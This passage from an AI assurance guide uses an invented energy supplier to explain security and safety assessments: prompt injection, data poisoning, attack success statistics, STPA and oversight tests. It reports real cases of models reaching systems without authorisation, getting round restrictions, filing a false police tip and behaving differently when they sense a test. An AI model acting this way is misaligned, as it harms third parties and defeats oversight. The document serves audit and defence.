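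The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. Some disclosure did get worse. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing its energy use. But Wan and colleagues also made the index stricter, replacing or changing all but nine of the 100 indicators, 55 of which were new, and added companies that had never taken part. The ranking within 2025 is therefore more informative than the fall from 2024. It is also becoming dated, since it covers models such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

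Releasing a model's weights isn't enough to make it transparent. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

The index gives companies credit for disclosing information but does not confirm that the information is correct. When a company scores highly, an assessor therefore has plenty of information to check.

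### What to keep private

Developers have real reasons to withhold some information, since competitors could copy a training method and attackers could study a detailed description of a filter to get around it. But the index suggests that much of this secrecy is a choice. IBM disclosed enough to score 95, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code. IBM and the consortium don't face quite the same competition as OpenAI or Google, so their example doesn't show that frontier developers could publish everything without any disadvantage. Given that example, though, a developer that withholds something should have to explain what harm disclosing it would cause. When the harm is real, the developer can often give assessors confidential access instead of publishing the information.

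Traceability conflicts with privacy because a log complete enough to rebuild every ranking contains thousands of letters about illness and debt. The supplier can store each letter once, in a restricted system, and put only a reference number in the logs. It should also set a deletion date that leaves customers enough time to complain. Deleting the letters early protects privacy but may leave a household unable to prove that the assistant ranked it wrongly.

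Customers need to know that software sorts the letters and that they should mention any medical equipment. The supplier might object that telling them about the ranking would teach them to game it. Publishing the model's exact instructions and the scoring formula could do that, but customers don't need either. If more households mention their oxygen machines, the ranking will be based on better information. Some people may lie, but staff can check a claim about equipment before deciding a case, which they can't do if an honest customer didn't know to mention it.

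## Assessing security

The energy supplier's letters and logs describe customers' illnesses and debts, which makes them valuable to fraudsters. A security assessor finds out what someone acting deliberately could do to the system or get it to do. The safety assessment covers harm that arises without an attacker.

### Threat modelling

The assessor starts with a threat model, a written account of what is worth protecting, who might attack it and by what route. For the invented supplier, it might begin like this:

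| Worth protecting | Who might attack | Possible route |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' addresses, medical details and debts | A fraudster; a violent former partner looking for an address | Text planted in a letter; a stolen staff password |
| The power to message customers | A fraudster with a false payment link | The assistant's own messaging permission |
| Places in the top 200 | A firm that writes hardship letters for a fee | Wording aimed at the model |
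| The daily ranking | An extortionist | A flood of letters; a break-in at a software supplier |

The type of attacker affects how many attempts to expect. A former partner may send two letters by hand, while a criminal group can automate thousands. According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. A threat model from 2024 may therefore still list the right motives but badly underestimate the number of attempts.

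It may also overestimate the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk from low-risk actors, but "orchestration", roughly how well attackers coordinate their tools, now does. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it may miss the most careful attackers.

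### Ordinary security

The assessor checks accounts, networks and suppliers as in any other security review, because an attacker with a stolen password doesn't need to trick a language model. At the energy supplier, they would ask whether the engineer who changed jobs in April can still alter the assistant's settings, and which contractors can open the shared drive where the letters are stored.

These checks have become more urgent. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally made for testing defences that lets AI agents probe a network. These agents search exhaustively, learn from their failures immediately and cost little to run. Within minutes, they can find a forgotten access key that might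 once have gone unnoticed for years.

The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses exploited in the AI-agent attacks it has seen are new, and that good practice would prevent nearly all of these attacks. The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. This is a strong argument for doing the basics first, but it doesn't show that the basics are enough to protect an AI system, because the NCSC was describing attacks that use AI, whatever their target.

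The software that connects an AI assistant to other systems can have ordinary flaws too. Many products make these connections through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the protocol, and bypassed security checks in an Amazon Web Services product. Developers had fixed the five flaws the researchers made public, but many of those reported privately remained unfixed. The assessor should list every connector, with its version and any known flaws.

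### Weaknesses specific to AI

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it has to read as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish between them. Anyone who can get text to the model can therefore try to give it instructions, which security specialists call prompt injection. The text might be in a web page, an email or, for the hardship assistant, a letter. The supplier can't solve the problem by accepting only trusted text, because the assistant's purpose is to read letters from outsiders.

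Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters the data a model learns from so that the model behaves badly, either in general or only when a certain phrase appears. The supplier doesn't train the language model, but it might tune its scoring software on staff corrections, which someone could tamper with. Screening each item separately isn't enough, because data that does little harm alone can be harmful in combination, as Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026). The assessor should also check where the data came from and who could change it.

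In an extraction attack, an attacker uses a model's answers to recover information that the model memorised in training or that is in its current context. With enough answers, the attacker can also train an imitation of the model. Theft of the weights is worse for a developer because the thief gets the model itself. The energy supplier holds no weights, so its assessor would concentrate on customer data.

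AI agents add another weakness because they act through accounts with permissions. An attacker who fools an agent can use those permissions without logging in. The hardship assistant can look up records and send messages, so planted text could cause it to expose a stranger's address. If the assistant could only produce a score, the same text could do little more than move a letter up or down the list.

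### Public catalogues of attacks and controls

Assessors can check their threat models against public catalogues. MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of the methods attackers use against AI systems, with countermeasures and real cases. It held 84 techniques in November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. It has since moved to monthly releases and expanded its coverage of agents (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). Assessors should therefore record which release they used.

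ATLAS is especially useful for setting priorities. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a "maturity" rating for each technique, based on how much evidence there is of its use. The lowest rating, "feasible", means the technique has worked in research. An assessor with only two weeks can start with the more mature techniques. ATLAS can also help assessors find the best place for a defence. MITRE (2026) used it to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identified "chokepoints", the techniques on which attackers rely. Blocking one can close several attack routes at once.

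ATLAS supplements ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary security. The October 2026 version of ATT&CK added techniques that use AI, as well as an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

OWASP, an open community of security specialists, publishes a shorter list of the ten most critical risks for applications that use language models. The table follows the order of the 2026 edition, as given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and adds a question for the invented supplier.

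| Risk | Question for the supplier |
|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Can text in a letter change what the assistant does? |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Can a message contain another customer's details? |
| 3. Excessive agency | Does the assistant have permissions it doesn't need? |
| 4. Supply chain | Do the bought model and connectors have unfixed flaws? |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Who can alter the data used for tuning? |
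| 6. Unbounded consumption | Could a flood of long letters stop the ranking or run up a huge bill? |
| 7. Misinformation | Could a message misstate a customer's rights? |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Can a customer extract the assistant's instructions? |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | If the assistant searches past letters, can it retrieve the wrong person's? |
| 10. Improper output handling | Does other software act on the model's output without checking it? |

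A contributor quoted by OWASP (2026) says this is the first edition in which the project weighed its experts' ranking against a large body of incident data. He says the ranking and the data match most clearly on excessive agency, and he recommends limiting what a fooled agent can reach. A list of ten can't replace a threat model, though, because an assessor who used only the list might never think of the former partner.

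NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, final since March 2025, provides common terms, but its detailed controls are unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes a project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to five cases: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. NIST is still drafting these overlays, so a vendor that claims in late 2026 to meet them is referring to unfinished documents. NIST's web page *Cyber SI Profile* describes a draft profile that covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. NIST is reviewing comments on that draft.

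### Mapping the system and reviewing controls

*AI Security Assurance* (Shukla, Wen and Katt, 2025) sets out an assessment sequence in which the assessor describes the system and its data flows, defines what to evaluate, models the threats, verifies the security requirements, tests the system, and states a level of confidence. The framework is conceptual, and its designers have not yet validated it in practice. Tracing the data flows before testing still makes sense, because testers who don't know where the data goes will probably attack only the obvious entry points.

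At the energy supplier, the assessor follows one letter from the web form through the shared drive, the language model, the scoring software and the case log to the message sent to the customer. At each step, they list who can read or change the data and which accounts the software uses.

Next, the assessor compares each permission with what the task requires. The assistant needs the record of the customer who sent the letter to write its message, but its account can open any customer's record. The only safeguard is a sentence in the assistant's instructions telling it to use the sender's record. That sentence makes a wrong lookup less likely but can't rule one out, because planted text may cause the model to disregard it.

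The testers then try to exploit this weakness on a copy of the system that holds invented customer records, so a successful attack exposes no real person's data. They send 200 letters containing planted text, some written by people and some generated by software. In three cases, the assistant's message includes details from another customer's record.

### Reading an attack success rate

Three successes in 200 attempts is 1.5%, which would look respectable as an error rate. If the assistant misranked 1.5% of ordinary letters, seven or eight a day would go wrong, and the rate would directly measure the harm. It doesn't directly measure the harm from attacks because an attacker, unlike an ordinary customer, can deliberately repeat the attempt and may need only one success.

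If attempts are independent, each fails with probability 0.985, so the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.985^*n*.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 50 | 53% |
| 200 | 95% |

An attacker who sends 50 letters is thus slightly more likely than not to obtain another customer's data.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker may gain nothing by resending a letter that failed, but can reuse wording that works. The frameworks that the NCSC describes adapt after failed attempts, so they should do better than the formula predicts. A limit of five letters a month per account would cut the monthly chance of success to about 7%, but an attacker with ten accounts would raise it back to 53%. The assessor should therefore also test whether the supplier notices a burst of suspicious letters, and how quickly it responds.

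The 1.5% is uncertain. With three successes in 200 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%, so the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts could be from 14% to 89%. Even with no successes in 200 attempts, the true rate could be almost 1.5%, which would give an attacker a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%, the testers would need about 2,900 failed attempts in a row.

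A security test covers only attacks like the ones the testers tried. No sample of attacks can represent everyone who might attack the system in the way that a sample of past letters can represent ordinary customers. The attack success rate also depends on the testers' skill, time and knowledge of the system, so the assessor should report all three alongside it.

### Rating the findings

An assessor rates a finding by what a successful attack would expose, who could attempt it, how many attempts it would take and whether anyone would notice. The data leak gets a high rating because anyone can send a letter and a single success could reveal where someone lives. Suppose the testers also got the assistant to reveal its general instructions in 40 of the 200 attempts. That attack succeeds far more often, but if the instructions contain no secrets, the finding should get a low rating.

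AI tools now find software flaws in bulk, and assessors shouldn't accept the tools' severity ratings unchecked. In an analysis cited in *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as critical or high, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers may have some incentive to rate flaws low, since a high rating means urgent work, but some reports describe no security flaw at all. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six others were of low severity. An assessor should ask for a demonstration that someone else can reproduce before counting a report as a finding.

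### Fixing and retesting

Fixing flaws can take much longer than finding them. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its models to look for flaws in important software, and it keeps a public ledger of some of the results. Poireault reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck analysed the ledger of 2 November 2026, which listed 4,866 flaws that maintainers had received but that weren't marked as fixed, and only 217 that were. Anthropic's own dashboard counts more fixes, with 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 disclosed (Anthropic, 2026). Cornelißen explains that the higher figure includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the report.

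The share fixed is therefore about 4% by one count and 12% by the other. Garrity also compares the 217 fixes with a total of 37,966 findings. That comparison is less fair because the total appears to consist of "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Checking is also a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October.

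These figures cover open-source software in general, but the energy supplier's systems probably contain some of it. The assessor should check how many known flaws remain open, for how long, and who is responsible for each. When a fix depends on somebody else, the supplier needs a temporary measure. For the data leak, it could switch off the assistant's record lookup the same day and send a message without personal details until its engineers finish a permanent fix.

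A filter that blocks suspicious letters would only lower the attack's success rate. A better fix is to have ordinary software restrict each lookup to the sender's record, whatever the model requests. The model might still act on planted text, but it would have no other customer's data to reveal. This only works if the sender is identified correctly. If the web form accepts a name and account number as proof of identity, the former partner can write in as the person he is looking for.

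A retest that repeats only the three successful letters would prove little, since a filter could recognise those letters and miss a paraphrase. The testers should vary them and also write new attacks designed to get past the fix. If the filter had no effect and the true success rate were still 1.5%, all 200 new attempts would fail about 5% of the time, so a retest with no successful attacks is fairly good evidence of some improvement. The restriction on lookups is easier to test. The testers use the assistant's account to request other customers' records directly, and the software should reject every request.

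The assessor should also rerun ordinary letters, because a security fix can damage the service. A filter that holds back anything resembling a command might stop a letter that begins "Please ignore my last letter" and then mentions an oxygen machine.

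## Assessing safety

A household that depends on an oxygen machine could lose power even if nobody attacks the system and everyone at the invented energy supplier follows the rules. A safety assessor starts from a harm like this, works out how the system and the people around it could cause the harm, and designs a test for each possible cause. An assessor who started from the available tests would probably measure whatever is easiest, such as average accuracy on ordinary letters.

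### Working back from the harm

One way to work backwards is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. Older methods mostly look for parts that might fail, while STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced a false landing signal as they unfolded, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected such signals, but the software's requirements didn't include them.

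STPA has four steps. In the first, the assessor names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss in the worst outside conditions, and it should be something the operator can control. For the energy supplier, the loss is a customer's death or injury, and the hazard is that the supplier disconnects a household on medical equipment. How long the household's backup battery lasts is an outside condition, because the supplier can't control it. Reversing the hazard gives the first safety constraint, which is that the supplier must not disconnect such a household. The second is that if the supplier does disconnect one, it must notice and restore the power quickly.

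In the second step, the assessor draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. At the supplier, managers set the cut-off at two hundred letters, the assistant ranks letters and sends messages, staff place holds, and the billing system disconnects unpaid accounts that have no hold. Staff see the top two hundred letters, a small daily sample of the rest, and any replies to the automatic messages.

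The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example at the supplier |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A letter mentions an oxygen machine, but staff place no hold |
| Giving it causes the hazard | The assistant sends a reassuring message to a customer in an emergency, who then doesn't phone |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff place the hold after the disconnection |
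| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The hold expires while the household still needs it |

In the fourth step, the assessor looks for reasons why these things might happen. People and software can act on wrong information about the situation. Thomas (2024) traces the Mars accident to a computer that had wrongly registered that it was on the ground. The supplier's staff could make a similar mistake, which no test of the language model would reveal. They read a low-ranked letter only if it is in the daily sample or the customer replies, so they usually cannot tell a customer in hospital from one who is happy with the payment plan.

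Each route to the hazard then needs its own test.

| Route to harm | Test |
|---|---|
| The assistant ranks an urgent letter too low | Run past urgent letters through a copy of the system |
| It does so more often for some customers | Compare miss rates between groups |
| Staff overlook the error | Plant known errors and count how many staff catch |
| A hold comes too late | Place holds at different times before a simulated disconnection |
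| The assistant does something outside its task | Make a record lookup fail and see whether it stops |

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every cause that older methods found and many others, and cost much less. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. STPA considers only the worst case and gives no probabilities. It can show that a hold might come too late, but the supplier needs tests and records to learn how often that happens.

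### Whether the test measures the right thing

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect a test's construct validity, which means that it measures what it is supposed to measure, and its ecological validity, which means that its conditions resemble real use.

The supplier's ranking test could easily lack construct validity. If staff label letters urgent because the writers sound desperate, the assistant can score well just by detecting distress. The labels should depend on facts, such as whether someone in the household relied on medical equipment at the time of the letter.

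If staff choose test letters only from those that somebody read at the time, they will leave out the ones that the assistant ranked low and nobody opened, which are the failures the test is meant to find. The assessor should also have staff search the unread letters for words such as "oxygen" and "dialysis" and check past disconnections against the register of medical equipment.

To reflect real conditions, the assessor should test each letter alongside a full day's post, including on some of the busiest days, because a letter's rank depends on what else arrives that day. The same letter might come 150th on a quiet Thursday and 260th on the Monday after a price rise.

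### Tolerance and sample size

Before the test, the supplier's board sets a tolerance that lets the assistant miss at most 2% of urgent letters from households on medical equipment. A letter counts as missed if it falls below the top two hundred. The supplier gets 125 of these urgent letters a year, so 2% is two or three misses. Other safeguards should catch some of the misses, so the board isn't accepting that two or three households will lose their power.

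The assessor tests the assistant on 300 of these letters, and it misses 12, or 4%. The 95% Wilson interval for the true miss rate runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%. The whole interval is above 2%, so the assistant fails. The supplier could expect between three and nine misses a year.

The board chose the tolerance before seeing the result, which matters because the supplier's general target is to put 95% of urgent letters in the top band. A manager who saw the 96% result before choosing a standard could have pointed out that it meets that target.

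Some results would be harder to interpret than this clear failure. With 300 letters, the interval would lie wholly below 2% only if the assistant missed at most one letter, and wholly above 2% only if it missed 11 or more. Two to ten misses would leave the question open. The board should decide in advance how to handle an open result. Because the supplier is the one claiming that the assistant is safe enough, it makes sense to treat an open result as leaving that claim unproven.

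This rule is hard to pass with only 300 letters. An assistant with a true miss rate of 1%, half the tolerance, would have only about a 20% chance of passing. Using more letters would make a good assistant less likely to fail, but 300 is already more than two years' supply. The assessor could add realistic invented letters, provided the report gives their results separately.

Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, since no failures in 300 independent tests is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If the 300 letters came from only 100 households that wrote three times each, and the assistant treated each household's letters alike, there would be only about 100 independent tests. A perfect score would then be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

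The supplier's engineers will want to see the 12 missed letters to fix the fault. But if they adjust the assistant until it ranks those letters correctly, the same test can no longer show whether it would rank new ones correctly. The assessor should withhold some letters from the engineers for the retest.

### Unequal performance across groups

An average can hide the fact that the system works badly for one group of customers. Suppose 60 of the 300 letters came from customers who had asked the supplier to write to them in a language other than English.

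| Customers' preferred language | Letters | Misses | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 240 | 6 | 2.5% | 1.1% to 5.4% |
| Another language | 60 | 6 | 10% | 4.7% to 20% |

If language made no difference, six or more of the 12 misses would fall in the smaller group less than 2% of the time. This result is fairly strong evidence of a real gap, as long as the assessor chose the comparison beforehand. An assessor who compared ten groups would have about a 16% chance of finding at least one gap this unlikely by luck alone.

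The tolerance should apply to each important group as well as to the average, but it is hard to show that a system is safe for a small group. With no misses in 60 letters, the true miss rate could still be about 5%, and it takes about 150 letters without a miss to show that the rate is below 2%. The report should describe a group with too few letters as untested, because readers may take "no significant difference" to mean that the assessor found equal treatment.

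If the supplier does not record characteristics such as ethnicity or disability, the assessor can change one detail in otherwise identical letters, such as the name or the fluency of the English, and see whether the rank changes. This test can reveal that the assistant responds to that detail, but the assessor needs real letters to find out how often this harms customers.

### Testing human oversight

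Companies often respond to a poor test result by saying that a person checks the output. An assessor can test how well this check works by giving reviewers outputs with known errors and measuring the share of errors they find.

Each working day, the supplier's staff check a batch of 50 letters from below the cut-off. Over two months, the assessor adds 40 urgent letters from invented customers to these batches, about one a day. Staff know that a test will happen during the year, but not when. They catch 26 of the 40, or 65%, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 78%.

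The daily check offers limited protection because staff read only 50 of the roughly 300 letters that fall below the cut-off each day. The chance that they see a misranked letter and recognise it is therefore about 11% (0.65 ÷ 6). At the measured miss rate, the assistant misranks about five letters a year from households on medical equipment, and the daily check would catch about one every two years. Reading the batch much more carefully would make little difference. Choosing the batch by searching for words like "oxygen" would help more.

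The real catch rate may be lower still, because people tend to overlook rare problems more often than common ones. The test supplied an urgent letter almost every day, while real ones are much rarer in these batches. The assessor should also count false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every error by flagging every letter, which would save no work.

### Dangerous capabilities

The developer of a highly capable model has to consider harms that go far beyond one customer's use of it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 paper that applies STPA to such models, derives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. Checking that constraint requires knowing what the model can do.

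Assessors use a capability evaluation to estimate the most a model can do to cause or contribute to serious harm, such as by breaking into a network or helping someone make a weapon. They describe how the harm might happen, pick out the hardest steps and turn them into tasks with clear scores. A common cybersecurity task is "capture the flag", in which the model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The assessors then compare the scores with a threshold set beforehand, such as the performance of skilled people.

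The assessor usually turns off the model's safeguards and gives it good tools and several attempts, so that a refusal or a poorly worded request doesn't hide what the model can do. A high score shows that the model can do the task, but it doesn't prove that the model could cause the whole harm, because practice tasks are often tidier than real ones. A low score is weaker evidence of what the model can't do, because someone with better tools might get a higher score from the same model. The energy supplier doesn't need to run these tests on the model it buys. It should ask the developer for the results and concentrate on what the assistant can do with its permissions.

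### Models that recognise a test

A test is meant to predict how a model will behave when nobody is testing it. The prediction is less reliable if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 tests, but it recognised 240 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves in ordinary use. Only the other 60 provide evidence about ordinary use, and they are consistent with a true rate of bad behaviour as high as about 5%, rather than the 1% for 300 tests. The assessor usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, and so can't calculate the correct figure.

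The concern has some experimental support. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes work published in August 2026 by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab. Its researchers kept the tasks the same but varied who appeared to be asking. When the person seemed to work for an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average. However, older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do, which removes one way of noticing the problem.

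Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse, because a model that thinks everything around it is simulated may see no reason to restrain itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

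That explanation is incomplete, though. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Other assessors can also change only the clues that suggest a test and see whether the behaviour changes.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that assessors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that they are watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use don't help to anticipate new problems. Both are right, and sampling works well alongside staged tests. Assessors can use staged tests to explore dangerous situations before they arise, then sample real use to check whether the model behaves as it did in the tests.

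### When tests cause harm

Assessors who give a model dangerous tasks and working tools can cause the harm they are trying to prevent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This 21% rate comes from one kind of challenge under unusual conditions, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude would do this in ordinary use. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

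Less dangerous tests have caused trouble too. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action on real websites and servers:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
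- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming that it might have seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered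 the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in October.

The gap in the instructions is easy to see afterwards, but a list of forbidden actions will always leave something out, so it is safer to have software permit only the actions a test needs. Even clear limits may fail if they exist only as instructions. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms to another government website instead of stopping before submission.

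Anthropic added containment in stages. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described an automatic classifier that watches for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic had also paused some training, and that the teams it had reassigned had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work.

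After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and began moving internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet enough. Cutting off internet access is the most convincing of these measures because it works even if a model finds a new way to misbehave. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking tool stopped every case in the October report, but its engineers already knew about those cases.

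The frequency of such actions is also unclear. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic's search for the more serious cybersecurity incidents is better documented. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident, which came to light after staff gathered transcripts to share with METR. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

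Finding all four known cases is a small test of the search. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and engineers who know the cases may design the search around them. The result makes a large number of missed incidents unlikely, but it can't rule out a few.

The supplier's assistant also needs a test for unintended actions. The assessor can make the record lookup fail and see whether the assistant stops and passes the letter to staff, tries another customer's record, or sends a message with invented details. Other trials can withhold the payment-plan template or give the assistant a request that its permissions don't cover.

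All of these tests have to run on a copy of the system. If the assessor fed 300 old letters into the live assistant, people who wrote years ago could receive messages about payment plans, and every old letter that reached the top two hundred would push out one from a current customer. The copy should have no connection to the real messaging or billing systems. Before the first test, the assessor should try to send a message from the copy to a phone in the room and confirm that it doesn't arrive.

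## Running the four assessments as one process

The invented energy supplier could hire a separate team for each domain and get four accurate reports. The governance team would report that nobody reviewed four model updates, the transparency team would report that the case log omits the model version, and the safety team would report a 4% miss rate for urgent letters from households on medical equipment. But no team would warn the board that, without the reviews and version numbers, nobody can be sure which model the 4% applies to. A joint assessment is meant to catch problems like this, and it also saves work.

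### What the assessors share

The joint team uses the scoping steps to agree one scope, then writes one description of the system. Suppose the security testers discover that the assistant can send messages, a capability missing from the supplier's technical file. They correct the shared description, and the safety assessor can add a test for invented advice the same day. If four separate teams each wrote their own description, they might never notice the differences.

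The team also needs shared terms, because assurance frameworks group the same ideas differently. Ward and colleagues compared a well-known review, which treats safety and security as one theme, with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which pairs security with resilience and keeps safety separate. Their own map of assurance needs lists "transparent" under seven of its 11 categories, including privacy and equity. An assessor who writes "transparency checked" should therefore specify what they checked.

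All evidence goes into one store, with a note of who collected each item, when, and which version of the system it concerns. Some items should have restricted access, since the letters contain medical details and a red-team report may contain working attacks.

Sharing interviews saves staff time. If four teams each interviewed the same six people, the supplier would arrange 24 interviews. A joint team can hold six longer ones and still see each person separately. Many questions also matter to several domains. For example, the governance, security and safety assessors all need to know who can switch off the assistant at a weekend.

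The team also uses one severity scale for all four assessments. A governance specialist might call a missed review a minor paperwork lapse, but if it casts doubt on the main safety result, the team should rate it as seriously as that result. A lead assessor settles such questions and is responsible for the overall conclusion.

The work might run in this order:

1. The lead assessor agrees the scope and the system description with the supplier.
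2. The team finds out which model version is running, whether the logs are complete and who can alter them.
3. Assessors read the documents and interview staff.
4. Specialists test their own domains and write up their findings.
5. The team goes through each finding and asks which other conclusions it affects.
6. The lead assessor settles the severity ratings and writes the joint conclusion.

Checking the version and the logs early is cheap, and a fault in either can make an expensive test worthless.

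### Mapping evidence to criteria

A control map, or crosswalk, is a table that links controls and evidence to the criteria they apply to. It lets an assessor collect a document once and use it several times.

| Evidence | What it can help to show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | Governance: who approved each update. Transparency: which version was live on a given date. Safety: whether the tested version is still in use | Whether the new version ranks letters well |
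| Incident record | Governance: who acted, and how fast. Transparency: whether the supplier told the customers affected. Safety: what harm occurred | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| Red-team report | Security: which attacks worked. Governance: whether anyone fixed the weaknesses. Safety: what harm misuse could cause | How the assistant treats ordinary letters |

The same method works for outside frameworks. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), which covers AI in road transport, breaks ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act's high-risk rules into 154 obligations and merges them into 12 controls. A city junction with 12 AI components needed 20 documents, 46% fewer than the 37 that three separate compliance efforts would produce. Sixteen of the 20 served all three frameworks.

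The saving ranged from 25% to 50% across four deployments and was smallest for the simplest, a rural junction with two components. Butt and colleagues invented all four deployments and drew up the list of 37 documents themselves, and no outside expert has checked their links between obligations. Their figures are good evidence that the frameworks overlap a lot, but they don't show how many hours an organisation would save. Even in the larger deployments, the 12 controls didn't cover about 8% of the obligations, such as internal audits and system registration. An assessor needs a separate list of these, because they are easy to forget when working from a map that omits them.

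### When reuse misleads

Before merging two obligations, Butt and colleagues ask whether both require the same action on the same thing, whether one document would satisfy an assessor for either, and whether meeting one always means meeting the other. The last condition often holds in only one direction. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 describes the required documentation in general terms, while the AI Act lists what the technical file must contain, including training methods, data sets and evaluation procedures. A file that meets the Act's list should therefore also satisfy the ISO clause, but one written for ISO could easily fail the Act.

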